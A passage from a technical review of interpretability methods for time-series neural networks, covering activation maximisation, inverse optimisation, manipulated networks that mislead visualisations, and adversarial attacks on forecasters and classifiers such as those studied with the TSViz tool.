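Either way, the two channels of the optimised input no longer agree, although they always do in real traffic. The software could keep them consistent by changing only the traffic and recalculating the derivative after every update. If *g*ₜ is the gradient for the traffic at time step *t* and *h*ₜ the gradient for the derivative, the correct gradient for a traffic value is *g*ₜ + *h*ₜ − *h*ₜ₊₁, because raising that value increases one difference and decreases the next. If *h* were 2 at every time step, the derivative channel would look influential when considered separately, but its contributions to the traffic gradient would cancel everywhere except at the ends of the series. Repeating the TSViz run with this rule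 would show how much of the derivative's influence remains when the two channels agree.

### What the pressure result can show

Siddiqui and colleagues write that inverse optimisation gives "a true picture" of the main reason for a network's prediction. Their best evidence is that no large new spikes appeared in the pressure channel, which would have cast doubt on the network or the method. The run also shows that the detector can report an anomaly with near certainty while its pressure input is still essentially noise.

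The detector may still use pressure even if the pressure seems to have changed very little in a plot. For example, if the total being maximised is 3 × torque + pressure, each gradient step moves the torque three times as far as the pressure, and nine tenths of the increase in the total comes from the torque.

The optimisation can also miss a filter entirely if the filter is inactive on the starting noise. For example, if a filter responds only when the pressure exceeds 5, standard normal noise will almost never activate it, so the ReLU outputs 0 and passes no gradient back. The optimisation would then leave the pressure unchanged, although a real pressure spike could still trigger the detector. Training would not have penalised such a filter, because the training data contained no pressure spikes labelled as normal.

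Two direct tests would be more conclusive than the optimised series. The first is to add spikes to the pressure in normal sequences and check whether the predicted probability rises. The second is to swap the pressure channels of different sequences, which would show whether the detector uses normal pressure as a reference for temperature or torque. The published result comes from a single run with one random start, and the researchers judged the change in pressure from a plot. Averaging the absolute change in each channel over a hundred starts would take little computing time for a network of this size.

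### Why unconstrained optimisation produces noise

Some of the noise in an optimised series is left over from the starting input. The gradient only changes features of the input that affect the output. In the example network, the first and last values of 2, 2, 5, 2 had gradient 0 throughout, so they stayed at 2. If they had started at random values, they would have kept those values, and an analyst might have tried to interpret them.

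The optimisation also adds rapid fluctuations of its own. The kernels may be part of the reason. The kernel −1, 1 responds most strongly to the fastest waves, so unconstrained optimisation will favour them. But this does not explain why networks whose kernels mostly pass low frequencies produce such patterns too. In *行動認識ニューラルネットの理解に向けた Activation Maximizaionの活用に関する検討*, a Japanese study of networks that recognise human activities, Yoshimura, Maekawa and Hara (2020) note that to their knowledge nobody had established the cause.

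Their own network takes one-second windows of 30 readings from accelerometers on people's limbs. When they optimised an input without constraints to maximise one filter's output, they got a jagged series with huge amplitudes. The filter's output was 15 times the 95th percentile of its outputs on the training data. Such a series shows how the filter behaves far outside the range in which the network normally operates.

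### Limiting the values

The simplest remedy is clamping, which resets any value outside a fixed range to the nearest limit. If real readings lie between 0 and 10, clamping turns the runaway series 2, −18, 25, 2 into 2, 0, 10, 2. Every reading is now possible, but the limits determine the height of the spike, so it doesn't show that the filter responds most strongly to a jump of exactly 10.

Clamping comes naturally to image networks because pixel values run from 0 to 255. Yoshimura and colleagues point out that acceleration has no comparable limits, and that filters differ in how strongly they react to the size of a signal. A range that suits one filter may be far too wide for another. They therefore limited each filter's output instead of the input, in two ways:

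- The software computes the mean and standard deviation of the filter's non-zero outputs on the training data and sets a threshold two standard deviations above the mean. It subtracts a penalty from the objective that grows with the average amount by which activations exceed this threshold.
- Before averaging the activation map, it replaces every activation above the threshold with a constant. Raising such an activation further no longer improves the objective, so its gradient disappears.

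For comparison, the researchers penalised input values beyond 1.5 times gravitational acceleration. One filter's output still reached about twice its top-5% threshold. With both output limits in place, the peak activations in most layers stayed close to the threshold.

They also checked whether the generated series resembled real movement. They took the ten steps with the highest activation from each series and searched the training windows for the most similar ten-step stretches. The output limits brought the generated stretches much closer to real ones, especially for filters in the second and third layers. This check measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, so a method that ignored the filter and returned an arbitrary training series would score very well. The comparison also excludes any series with amplitudes above 10 times gravity as a failed run, which favours methods that fail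 often.

### Penalising rapid changes

Another group of remedies makes the series smoother. The software can blur it between steps with a moving average, or subtract a penalty for rapid changes from the quantity it maximises. The most common penalty is the total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring values:

TV(*x*) = Σₜ |*x*ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ|

Some versions square the differences or raise them to another power. The choice can determine what the analyst sees. All the series in this table bring the output of the example network to 10:

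| Series | Shape | Sum of absolute changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 6, 2 | Spike after a dip | 10 | 42 |
| 2, 2, 7, 2 | Spike | 10 | 50 |
| 2, 2, 7, 7 | Step | 5 | 25 |
| 2, 2.95, 6.76, 8.67 | Gradual climb | 6.67 | 19 |

Without a penalty, gradient descent starting from the series 2, 2, 5, 2 ends at the spike after a dip. Among series that give the same output, total variation favours the step, and squared differences favour the climb. The network is the same in each case, so the difference in shape comes entirely from the penalty. This is a particular problem for the anomaly detector, because a strong smoothness penalty would remove the isolated spikes it learned to detect.

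Researchers have also moved the optimisation into the frequency domain, where the software describes the series as a sum of waves and adjusts the strength of each wave instead of each reading. The benefit comes from restrictions that are easy to impose on waves, such as leaving out everything above 20 Hz or taking smaller steps for high frequencies. Without such restrictions, plain gradient steps on the waves lead to exactly the same series as plain steps on the readings, provided the Fourier transform is scaled to preserve distances.

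Optimising an input in the frequency domain often produces results that look periodic, because each wave extends over the whole series. An isolated spike requires precisely aligned waves of nearly every frequency. The method therefore suits vibration or brain rhythms better than point anomalies.

### A combined method on engine recordings

One recent method for series combines several of these remedies in a single loss. Here *S*(*x*) is the activation that the optimised series *x* produces, *S*₀ is a target activation and *m* is the number of time steps:

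loss = |*S*(*x*) − *S*₀|² / |*S*₀|² + λ₁ Σ|*x*ₜ|^α + λ₂ Σ|*x*ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ|^β + λ₃ × (1/(*m* − 1)) Σ|*x*ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ|

The first term measures how far the activation is from the target. The method is a form of activation maximisation, but this term moves the activation towards a specified level, as inverse optimisation does. The second term discourages large values. Its exponent α lies between 4 and 6, and at 6 a reading of 2 adds 64 times as much to the penalty as a reading of 1. The third term is total variation with an exponent β between 1 and 2. The last term is the average absolute change per step. When β is 1, the last two terms differ only by a constant factor, so including the last one has the same effect as increasing λ₂.

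The search starts from a real series whose activation is close to the class average. Between steps, the software blurs and clamps the series, and it adds random noise when the loss stops improving. Suitable weights λ vary between datasets and are found by grid search. This gives the analyst considerable freedom, because several settings may produce plausible pictures that suggest different things about what the network detects.

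The method was tested on FordA, a benchmark of car-engine recordings with 500 time steps each, with a ResNet that classifies 95% of the test recordings correctly. The test compared the activations of generated and real series by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a dataset relative to the data's spread in each direction. When the method aimed for the centre of a class, the generated series were at distances of 1.6 and 1.3 for the two classes. The most distant real recordings were at 5.2 and 4.6, so by this measure the generated series looked typical of their classes.

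The generated series themselves, however, lay at distances of about 124 million and 56 million, roughly two million times those of the most distant real recordings, which lay at 56 and 34. A frequency-domain method did far better on this measure, producing series at about 430 times the largest real distance for one class and 1.6 times for the other.

The agreement in activations is weaker evidence than it appears, because the series were optimised to produce typical activations. The enormous distances need not come from readings millions of times too large, and a plot of the generated series can look quite reasonable. Neighbouring readings in a smooth recording are almost equal, so the difference between them hardly varies. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.001, a difference of 1 counts as 1,000 standard deviations.

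The test does show that the ResNet gives typical activations to inputs that lack the fine structure of any real engine recording. This could mean that the network has learned an abstract pattern and rightly ignores the rest, or that training never constrained its behaviour on such inputs. The optimised series alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Brain recordings that maximise a class score

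In *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG*, Truong, Makeig and Delorme (2021) compared optimised series with real recordings from the same task. Their network predicts a person's sex from two seconds of 24-channel resting EEG. The data came from 1,574 participants, and each participant's recordings appeared in only one of the training, validation and test sets. The network correctly classified 80.6% of individual samples, and 85.1% of participants by majority vote over 40 samples each.

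The researchers first looked for the real samples that produced the highest class totals. Some of these were not plausible brain activity. Among correctly classified female samples, the one with the highest total had strong slow drifts, probably from eye movements. Even real samples can therefore be misleading, because a network's most extreme responses may be to artefacts. Adding up the totals for each participant reduced the influence of single odd samples. In the results, the spectra of misclassified participants resembled those of correctly classified participants of the other sex.

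For activation maximisation, Truong and colleagues used the class scores before the softmax, so that the software could not raise the probability of "male" merely by lowering the score for "female". They added penalties on total variation and on the sum of absolute values, the second of which favours readings of exactly zero. They also shifted the input by a random amount before each pass through the network. This technique, called jitter, favours patterns that tolerate small shifts, because a pattern that works only at one exact position gains little from steps computed at other positions. The series hardly changed after 400 steps.

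They generated 20 series for each class from different random starts. The male series had a clear peak at 7 to 8 Hz, near the top of the theta band, and the female series did not. The penalties alone cannot explain this difference because they were the same for both classes, but they may well have affected what the classes had in common. The series that maximised first-layer filters had spectra that fell smoothly towards high frequencies, as raw EEG spectra do, although the total variation penalty would push any series in that direction.

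To check this result, Truong and colleagues compared the spectra of real male and female samples in the validation set. These differed between 5 and 8 Hz, and also in the alpha band around 10 Hz. The peak in the generated series therefore matches a real difference between the groups, which is more than most demonstrations of activation maximisation establish, but this doesn't prove that the network relies on that difference. They conclude that the network focuses mainly on the theta band, and suggest that alpha differences appear mostly in samples that are already easy to classify. Filtering the 5 to 8 Hz band out of the real recordings and measuring the loss of accuracy would test this directly, especially if the same were done for the alpha band.

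### Networks with misleading visualisations

An optimised input can also be unrelated to what a network does on real data. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by altering image networks. In one example, an output responds to photographs of feathers, but activation maximisation shows a doughnut.

The trick uses a small classifier *E* that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an optimised image. This is easy to learn, since optimisation starts from noise and its images look artificial at every stage. If *F* is the response to feathers, *D* the response to doughnuts and *k* a large constant, the added circuit computes

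ReLU(*D* − *kE*) + ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

For a photograph, *E* is 1, so the first part is 0 and the second equals *F*. For an optimised image, *E* is 0 and only *D* remains, so the optimiser climbs the gradient of the doughnut response. Geirhos and colleagues applied this to the whole last layer of the image network Inception-V1 and could make it display any picture they liked, including the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the small classifier occasionally misclassified a photograph as an optimised image.

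Their other method adds filters that stay inactive on natural images and activate only when the original response exceeds its normal range, as it does during unconstrained optimisation. Accuracy did not change, but all 512 filters in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced almost identical visualisations.

The same construction works on a series. Suppose real readings always lie between 0 and 10, and add this term to the output of the example network, where *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the first three readings:

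ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₂ + 10*x*₁ − 110)

The jump *x*₃ − *x*₂ is at most 10 and 10*x*₁ is at most 100, so the term is 0 for every real series. Starting from 2, 2, 5, 2, the optimiser widens the jump between the second and third readings until it exceeds 90. The added term then becomes active, and its gradient of 10 for the first reading is larger than any other. The final picture shows an enormous first reading, even though that reading has no effect on the prediction for any real series. Clamping the input to between 0 and 10 would prevent this, but it would not necessarily stop the classifier-based circuit, which depends on telling real inputs from generated ones. The FordA distances suggest that telling them apart would be easy for series too.

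Few analysts have to worry about sabotaged networks, but an outside auditor who receives a finished model does. Geirhos and colleagues advise against relying on these visualisations for such audits. To test whether something similar happens in ordinary networks, they took the image that maximises each class's output in an unaltered Inception-V1 and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same class.

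A similarity score of 1 means that two images are as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means that they are as similar as photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third. The network thus produced the "cat" output for both an optimised picture of a cat and a photograph of a cat, but processed them differently in most of its layers.

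This measurement covers only one image network, so the mismatch could be larger or smaller for time series. The procedure is easy to apply to time series, however, because it requires only activations and class labels. An analyst could compare an optimised anomalous sequence with real anomalous sequences in all three convolutional layers of the TSViz detector. Agreement in one late layer, which is what the FordA test measured, would not be enough. A mismatch in any layer would be a clear warning that the visualisation may be unreliable, although agreement in all three would not prove that it is reliable.

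### What a maximum leaves undetermined

Geirhos and colleagues' mathematical argument also applies to time series, because it does not depend on the inputs being images. They assume that activation maximisation works perfectly and that the analyst learns which inputs produce the highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are. They then ask how well the analyst can predict the response to some other input. A guess halfway between the highest and lowest responses is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error.

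Visualising the inputs that give a detector's highest and lowest responses does not show how it responds to other inputs. For example, with two input channels, let *q* be the height of a torque spike and *r* the height of a temperature spike, both between 0 and 1. One detector outputs (3*q* + *r*)/4 and another outputs (*q* + 3*r*)/4. Both give their highest response, 1, when both spikes are at full height, and their lowest, 0, when there are no spikes, so their visualisations are identical. But for a full torque spike alone, the first detector outputs 0.75 and the second 0.25, so the analyst cannot tell from the visualisations whether the response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

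The proof concerns worst-case guarantees and does not imply that visualisations are usually wrong. An analyst often has other information, such as the network's responses to real series. Knowing a strict enough limit on how fast the response can change with the input also helps. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and always showing them with examples from the dataset. One real sequence with a spike in torque but not in temperature would be enough to distinguish the two detectors above.

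## Using adversarial examples to inspect a network

An adversarial attack also changes an input by gradient steps, but it starts from a real series and can alter each reading only slightly. The result stays close to real sensor data, unlike many series produced by activation maximisation. Most research on these attacks concerns security, but Siddiqui and colleagues included them in TSViz to find the small changes to a series that most affect the output.

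### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method. It changes every reading by the same amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss *L*:

*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

The sign function gives 1 for a positive gradient, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Suppose the correct forecast for the series 2, 2, 5, 2 is 7, so the example network's output of 6 is too low and the loss grows as the output falls. The output's gradient is 0, −2, 2, 0. With ε = 0.1, the method therefore raises the second reading and lowers the third. The series becomes 2, 2.1, 4.9, 2 and the output falls to 5.65.

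The gradient predicted an output of 5.6. The prediction is slightly off because the second reading now exceeds the first, so the filter also responds to that small rise. The iterative version, also known as the basic iterative method, allows for such effects by taking many small steps of size α and recomputing the gradient after each one:

*x* ← Clip(*x* + α × sign(∂*L*/∂*x*))

If a reading has moved further than ε from its original value, Clip moves it back to the limit. In the example, ten steps of 0.01 produce the readings 2.09, 2.1, 4.9 and 2, with an output of 5.605. From the second step on, the method also raises the first reading, which keeps the extra response small.

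A plot of these changes would show three readings that each moved by about 0.1, but they are not equally important. Restoring the first reading to 2 raises the output by only 0.045, while restoring the third to 5 raises it by 0.2. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so the plot shows the direction of each reading's effect but not its size. A saliency map keeps the size of the gradient but discards its sign.

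For a forecaster, the direction of the attack depends on the network's error. The attack pushes the forecast away from the correct value, so it raises a forecast that was too high and lowers one that was too low. An analyst usually doesn't know the correct value for a new series. For classifiers, *Time series adversarial attacks* (Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) suggests using the predicted class in place of the true one. This fails for a forecaster trained on squared error, because the loss between a forecast and itself has a gradient of zero and the attack leaves the series unchanged. The analyst can instead use the sign of the forecast's gradient with respect to the input, changing the series once to raise the forecast and once to lower it.

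### Fragility and decisive changes

Siddiqui and colleagues use the attack to examine how fragile the network is and which very small changes strongly affect its output. They find the second question more interesting, but concede that it is hard to answer if the network is highly susceptible to attack.

A straight-line estimate shows why. If every reading moves by ε in the most effective direction, then

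change in output ≈ ε × Σ |∂output/∂*x*ₜ|

The sum, which is 4 in the worked example, is the total of the saliency map before rescaling. A network can be fragile because a few readings have large gradients or because many have small ones. In the second case, the attack succeeds because hundreds of small effects add up. The plot looks much the same in both cases, because the sign method moves a reading with a tiny gradient as far as one with a large gradient.

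A network's fragility has to be measured over many inputs, because one successful attack shows only that the network can fail near one series. This requires attacking a whole test set at several values of ε and recording how often the prediction changes.

### The two TSViz attacks

Siddiqui and colleagues attacked one series for each of their networks, using the iterative method with 1,000 steps of 0.0001 and a limit of 0.1.

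| | Anomaly detector | Traffic forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the attack | 95.76% probability of an anomaly | −0.979 |
| Output after the attack | 35.55% probability of an anomaly | −0.279 |
| Most visible change | Modest cut to the main peak | Changes to the derivative channel |

They think the lower peak fits their understanding of the detector, since the peak was the main reason for the original prediction. They also note that a small cut caused a large drop in probability, which they take as a sign that the network is fragile.

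The total before the sigmoid fell by about 3.7, from 3.1 to −0.6, although no reading changed by more than 0.1. If a single reading at the peak had caused the whole drop, the total's gradient with respect to that reading would have had to average at least 37 as the reading changed. If all 150 readings had contributed equally, an average gradient of about 0.25 would have been enough. The published plot is compatible with either explanation, because it shows only that lowering the peak reduces the probability of an anomaly.

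To help distinguish between the explanations, the analyst could run the network twice more, first with only the change at the peak and then with every change except that one. If the probability stays near 95% in the first run and falls in the second, the attack did not depend on the change at the peak.

One can also trace the attack through the filters. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that does this for image networks. It ranks the filters of the last convolutional layer by how vulnerable they are to an attack, and shows which parts of the image activate a chosen filter before and after it. The TSViz detector suits this analysis well because its last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single dense layer. The drop of 3.7 therefore equals the sum of the changes in that layer's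 activations, each multiplied by its dense weight. Adding up these products for each of the 64 filters would show whether a few filters account for the drop, which a plot of the changed input alone cannot show.

The step size also affects what the plot means. Since 1,000 steps of 0.0001 add up to exactly 0.1, a reading can reach the limit but not pass it, and clipping has no effect. Choosing the step size this way is common. *GENADA* (2026) allows step sizes from ε divided by the number of steps up to ε, and TSViz uses the lowest value in that range. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) also uses the lowest value, with 200 steps of 0.001 and a limit of 0.2.

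With these settings, a reading moves by the full 0.1 only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout the attack. A reading that ends up 0.06 higher may have taken 800 steps up and 200 down. A small change in the plot therefore means the gradient reversed or vanished, not that the reading has little influence.

### Why the derivative channel stands out

Most of the forecaster's filters responded more strongly to the traffic, but the attack worked mainly through the derivative, as the inverse optimisation run had done. Siddiqui and colleagues report this contrast without explaining it. The explanations below are analysis rather than findings from their experiments, and more than one may be true.

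One cause may again be that the saliency maps describe individual filters, which can differ greatly in how much they affect the forecast. Suppose nine filters respond to the traffic and each have a weight of 0.01 in the forecast, while a tenth responds equally strongly to the derivative and has a weight of 1. Most filters then respond to the traffic, but the forecast depends almost entirely on the derivative. The saliency map of the output takes these weights into account, so summing it within each channel would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report these sums.

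Gradients can also change during the attack, as the first reading's gradient does in the worked example, so a saliency map of the original series doesn't show influence that appears only later. Comparing the forecaster's saliency maps before the first step and after the last would show how much the gradients had changed.

Finally, the derivative may only look more changed than the traffic. Both channels can move by up to 0.1, but the derivative of a smooth series covers a much smaller range than the series itself. If the traffic follows a sine wave between −1 and 1 that repeats every 50 steps, its derivative stays between about −0.126 and 0.126, so a change of 0.1 is 5% of the traffic's range and 40% of the derivative's. If the two were plotted at the same height, the traffic would look almost untouched and the derivative badly distorted, even if both had contributed equally to the new forecast.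 This effect would be weaker or absent if Siddiqui and colleagues scaled each channel separately before training, but they don't mention any scaling in their description of the network.

This last explanation does not work for inverse optimisation, which doesn't move all values equally and started from noise with the same spread in both channels. The derivative probably does influence the forecaster considerably, at least when the software can change it freely.

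Attacking one channel at a time would measure how much each channel affects the forecast. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) describes a similarly restricted attack, which leaves chosen series unchanged and alters only a limited part of the rest. For the TSViz forecaster, one run could hold the traffic fixed and another the derivative, with the same limit for both. The resulting shifts in the forecast could then be compared regardless of how the plots are drawn.

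### Changes that no traffic series could produce

The attack, like inverse optimisation, changes the traffic and its derivative independently, which is a more basic problem that a fair comparison between the channels would not solve.

Suppose both channels share one scale and the attack adds 0.1 to the derivative at all 50 steps. The traffic would then have to rise by an extra 0.1 per step, ending the window 5 above the original. But the attack keeps the traffic channel within 0.1 of the original, so no traffic series matches this input. If the changes to the derivative alternate between 0.1 and −0.1, the traffic only has to ripple by 0.1, which is within the limit. Whether an attacked series is possible therefore depends on the order of the changes as well as their size.

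The limits on a consistent change follow from the definition of the derivative. If *u*ₜ is the change to the traffic at step *t*, the derivative changes by *u*ₜ − *u*ₜ₋₁. With every *u*ₜ between −0.1 and 0.1, the derivative can change by up to 0.2 in either direction at a single step. But its changes over any run of consecutive steps also sum to at most 0.2 in either direction, because the intermediate terms cancel.

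An analyst can respect these limits by changing only the traffic signal and recomputing the derivative after every step, as in the corrected form of inverse optimisation. The software moves each traffic reading by α according to the sign of its combined gradient, and clips only the traffic to within ε of the original. The attack also has to include the reading just before the window, because the first derivative value depends on it.

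This takes little programming. The derivative is a convolution with the kernel [−1, 1], so one can place a fixed convolutional layer with that kernel in front of the trained network, and backpropagation will combine the gradients automatically.

The result can differ greatly from the published attack's, in either direction. The table shows two hypothetical forecasters that ignore the traffic channel and use only the derivative. Both reproduce the 0.70 shift that Siddiqui and colleagues found.

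| How the forecast uses the derivative | Shift when the derivative changes freely | Largest shift when only the traffic changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 × the sum of all 50 values | 0.70 | 0.028 |
| 7 × the last value | 0.70 | 1.40 |

No real change in traffic of this size has much effect on the first forecaster. It appears fragile because of a drift that is inconsistent with the traffic channel. The second forecaster is twice as fragile as it appears under the free attack, because raising the last reading and lowering the previous one changes the last derivative value by 0.2.

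The published attack does not show which of these the TSViz forecaster resembles. It is evidence that the network has learned to use the derivative channel and does not check one channel against the other. It is much weaker evidence about how the forecast would change if the traffic were slightly different, which is what most users of a forecaster would want to know.

Channels in sensor data are often related, though not always as exactly as a signal and its derivative. One of Mode and Hoque's datasets records a household's electricity use, with separate channels for active power, reactive power, voltage and current. Power depends on voltage and current, but the attack gives each channel its own changes, so some of the altered readings may be combinations that no household could produce.

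### How often these attacks succeed

Later studies ran the same attacks on far more data. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, trained a ResNet on each of 85 benchmark datasets and attacked the test series with a limit of 0.1. On average, the single-step method reduced accuracy by 43.2% and the iterative method by 56.9%. High susceptibility is normal for networks of this kind. This matters for TSViz because Siddiqui and colleagues expect an attack on a highly susceptible network to reveal little about what is important to its predictions.

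Short series were harder to attack. ItalyPowerDemand, whose series have 24 steps, was the second most resistant dataset, and the example that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues plot needed a limit of at least 0.3. They explain that a shorter series has fewer readings to change. This agrees with the straight-line estimate, which adds up the effect over all readings. An analyst therefore cannot conclude from resistance alone that one network relies on more robust evidence than another if their inputs differ in length.

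On the engine recordings in FordA, the single-step method became less effective at larger perturbation limits, while the iterative method brought accuracy close to zero. The gradient at the original input is a poor predictor of the effect of a large step, so a plot of one large step may show changes that don't help fool the network, or that even help it classify the input correctly.

For forecasting, Mode and Hoque compared a convolutional network with two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU. The table shows how much the iterative attack increased the root mean squared error.

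| Data | Convolutional network | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | 25.9% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Google share price | 35.2% | 27.2% | 28.9% |

Some individual forecasts changed much more than these averages. At one hour, the convolutional network's forecast of household power fell from 2.10 to 0.37 kilowatts, a drop of 82%. At another, it rose from 4.51 to 6.94 kilowatts. A reader who sees only the most extreme example will overestimate how fragile the network typically is. The TSViz paper shows one attack per network and doesn't explain how the series were chosen, so readers can't tell whether its examples are typical.

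Both studies also tested whether the altered series fool other networks. Series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues altered to fool the ResNet reduced the accuracy of a fully convolutional network by 42.8%. In Mode and Hoque's share-price data, series altered to fool the convolutional network raised the GRU's error by 23.4%, compared with 28.9% for an attack on the GRU itself. A change that transfers probably exploits something both networks learned from the data. An analyst could therefore give less weight to changes that affect only one trained network. However, a shared weakness may not correspond to anything meaningful in the signal.

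### The attack shapes the picture

Pialla and colleagues observed that iterative sign attacks leave conspicuous spikes and sawtooth patterns in a series, whereas the same methods alter an image almost invisibly. The sawtooth results partly from the method, since clipping holds many changes at exactly ε or −ε. To avoid it, Pialla and colleagues search for a change *r* that makes this sum as small as possible:

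−μ × *D* + α × ‖*r*‖ + λ × Σ |*r*ₜ₊₁ − *r*ₜ|

*D* measures how much the class probabilities change, and ‖*r*‖ is the square root of the summed squared changes to the series. The last term is the total variation of those changes, so it does not penalise a spike in the original recording. In activation maximisation, the same penalty applies to the series itself and would flatten the spike.

In tests on 128 datasets, the method fooled InceptionTime, a convolutional classifier, about as often as the iterative sign attack did. Removing the smoothness term made it succeed more often on almost every dataset. Rapid fluctuations seem to help fool these networks, but they are not necessary. A sawtooth in an adversarial example therefore does not show that the network relies on sawtooth patterns in real data, because a smooth change to the same series may have the same effect. The location of the changes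 is more informative if several kinds of attack concentrate on the same stretch.

*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) changes only the shapelet, the subsequence that best separates the classes. Because this location is chosen in advance, a plot of the result can't reveal which part of the series the network relies on. The restriction could still help an analyst test whether a detector relies on a particular stretch. If it does, attacks confined to that stretch should succeed more often than attacks confined to other stretches of the same length.

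An attack can also change the correct answer. If it flattens an anomalous peak so far that the sequence becomes normal, the new prediction is right, and the altered series is a counterfactual rather than an example of a mistake. People can't judge this by eye on most time series, so Pialla and colleagues compared each altered series with its nearest neighbour under DTW and checked whether the neighbour's class had changed. It usually had not on most of the roughly 20 datasets they tried, but on three, the check assigned every altered series to one class. They conclude that the true classes had changed there, although a nearest-neighbour classifier can be wrong too. The TSViz anomaly data would allow a firmer answer, because the researchers generated the anomalies and know what a normal sequence looks like.

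Making a network less fragile might make attacks on it easier to interpret. Pialla and colleagues added smoothly altered series to the training data (adversarial training) and then repeated the smooth attack. It succeeded less often on 122 datasets and never succeeded on 72 of them. Fooling such a network takes a larger or different change, which may have more to do with the real distinction between the classes. They did not test this idea or report how the retrained networks respond to other attacks. An explanation of the retrained network also doesn't apply to the original one, since their weights differ.

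### Asking for a particular forecast

The sign method is designed only to make a forecast worse. A targeted attack searches for a small change to the input that produces a chosen forecast, so an analyst can ask, for example, what would have raised the forecast by 10%. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets targets of this kind for two forecasters, PatchTST and DLinear. Its method jointly minimises the distance to the target and the size of the change. It also compares the frequencies in the altered input with those in the original, and the frequencies in the forecast with those in the target.

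On one dataset of transformer measurements, PatchTST's forecasts were on average 0.358 away from the target before any attack. The single-step sign method reduced this distance to 0.264, and Fre-CW reduced it to 0.198. Fre-CW brought the forecasts closer to the target than the sign methods did on all six datasets.

The penalty on size makes the plot easier to interpret than that of a sign attack, because readings with little effect on the forecast tend to change little. But the frequency terms add up absolute differences, which tends to favour altering only a few frequencies. A clean wave in the plotted change may therefore come from these terms rather than from the forecaster.

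Neither of these forecasters is a convolutional network. An attack adds little to an explanation of DLinear, because it is a linear model and its weights already show how any change to the input affects the forecast. The weights of a network with ReLUs are not enough to show this, so an attack can help explain the network.

### One change for each moment in time

A forecaster that runs continuously receives the same reading many times. If each window has 96 steps, a reading enters at the end of the window and moves one place towards the beginning with each new forecast. Attacks on separate windows can raise that reading in one window and lower it in the next, even though it is a single historical value. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, require the change to each reading to be the same in every window. At each step of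 the attack, they add up the gradients from all the windows that contain the reading, then use the sign of an average of these sums over the current and earlier steps.

The researchers attacked forecasters including TimesNet, a convolutional network. The table compares their method with an iterative sign attack that also averages gradients over steps but treats each window separately. To give that attack one change per reading as well, they picked a window at random for each reading and used the change from that window.

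| Data | Increase in squared error, separate windows | Increase in squared error, shared changes |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 7.2% | 13.8% |
| Electricity consumption | 7.6% | 24.2% |
| Road traffic | 3.8% | 15.5% |

The separate attacks were bound to lose some of their effect, because mixing changes from different windows breaks up patterns that may work only as a whole. The figures still show that a consistent change can do considerable damage. They also suggest that a plot from a single window, like the one for the TSViz forecaster, shows something specific to that window. An attack that raises a reading in that window might have to lower the same reading to damage the next forecast.

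Su and colleagues also limit each change to 10% of the reading, so a reading near zero can hardly move, however strongly the forecast depends on it. If the data are scaled to an average of zero, the plot will show the smallest changes at ordinary readings and the largest at extreme ones, which an analyst could easily mistake for a pattern in the network's behaviour. Using the same limit for every reading avoids this, and the method of adding up gradients still works.

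For the TSViz forecaster, an attack on the signal alone can easily meet the requirement of one change per reading. The software would store one change for each traffic reading, recompute the derivative in every window that contains that reading, and sum the gradients from those windows before taking the sign.

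## How interactive interfaces combine the views

An analyst investigating a suspicious prediction often needs several of these displays in turn. For example, a saliency map may highlight one stretch of the series, and the analyst can then edit that stretch in a copy of the series to test whether it affects the output. Interactive tools put these displays in one program and let the user move between them. TSViz starts from the network's filters, whereas most later tools start from the dataset.

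### A network as a 3D scene

TSViz consists of two programs. The back end runs the network and computes gradients with the libraries Keras and TensorFlow. The front end is a 3D scene that Siddiqui and colleagues built with the video game engine Unity. It requests results from the back end over a web interface, so the same scene can display a different network. The team expects TSViz to work for any deep network that provides gradients, though they demonstrate it only on their two convolutional networks.

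The scene has five levels:

1. An overview of the network, with its layers in order
2. The most important filters in each layer
3. The same filters, grouped by the similarity of their activation maps
4. Inverse optimisation
5. Adversarial examples

On the second level, a control hides all filters below a chosen percentile of importance, so a given setting always shows the same share of filters, however many affect the prediction. In the anomaly detector's layer of 64 filters, keeping the top quarter leaves 16 curves. If only three filters affect the prediction, 13 of those curves are clutter, while if 30 do, the control hides at least 14 that matter. Showing the hidden filters' share of the total importance would warn the user when the control hides filters that affect the prediction.

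The third dimension makes the curves harder to compare. In a perspective view, a curve twice as far away looks half as tall, so an activation map can look weak just because it is at the back. Curves in front can also cover those behind them. To show the detector's filter groups clearly, Siddiqui and colleagues drew them in a flat grid instead.

The levels also seem to work separately. The team describes no way to take an adversarial example from the fifth level back to the second to see which filters respond differently to it. They report no user tests, so it is unknown whether analysts can navigate the scene or draw correct conclusions from it.

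### A dataset as rows of pixels

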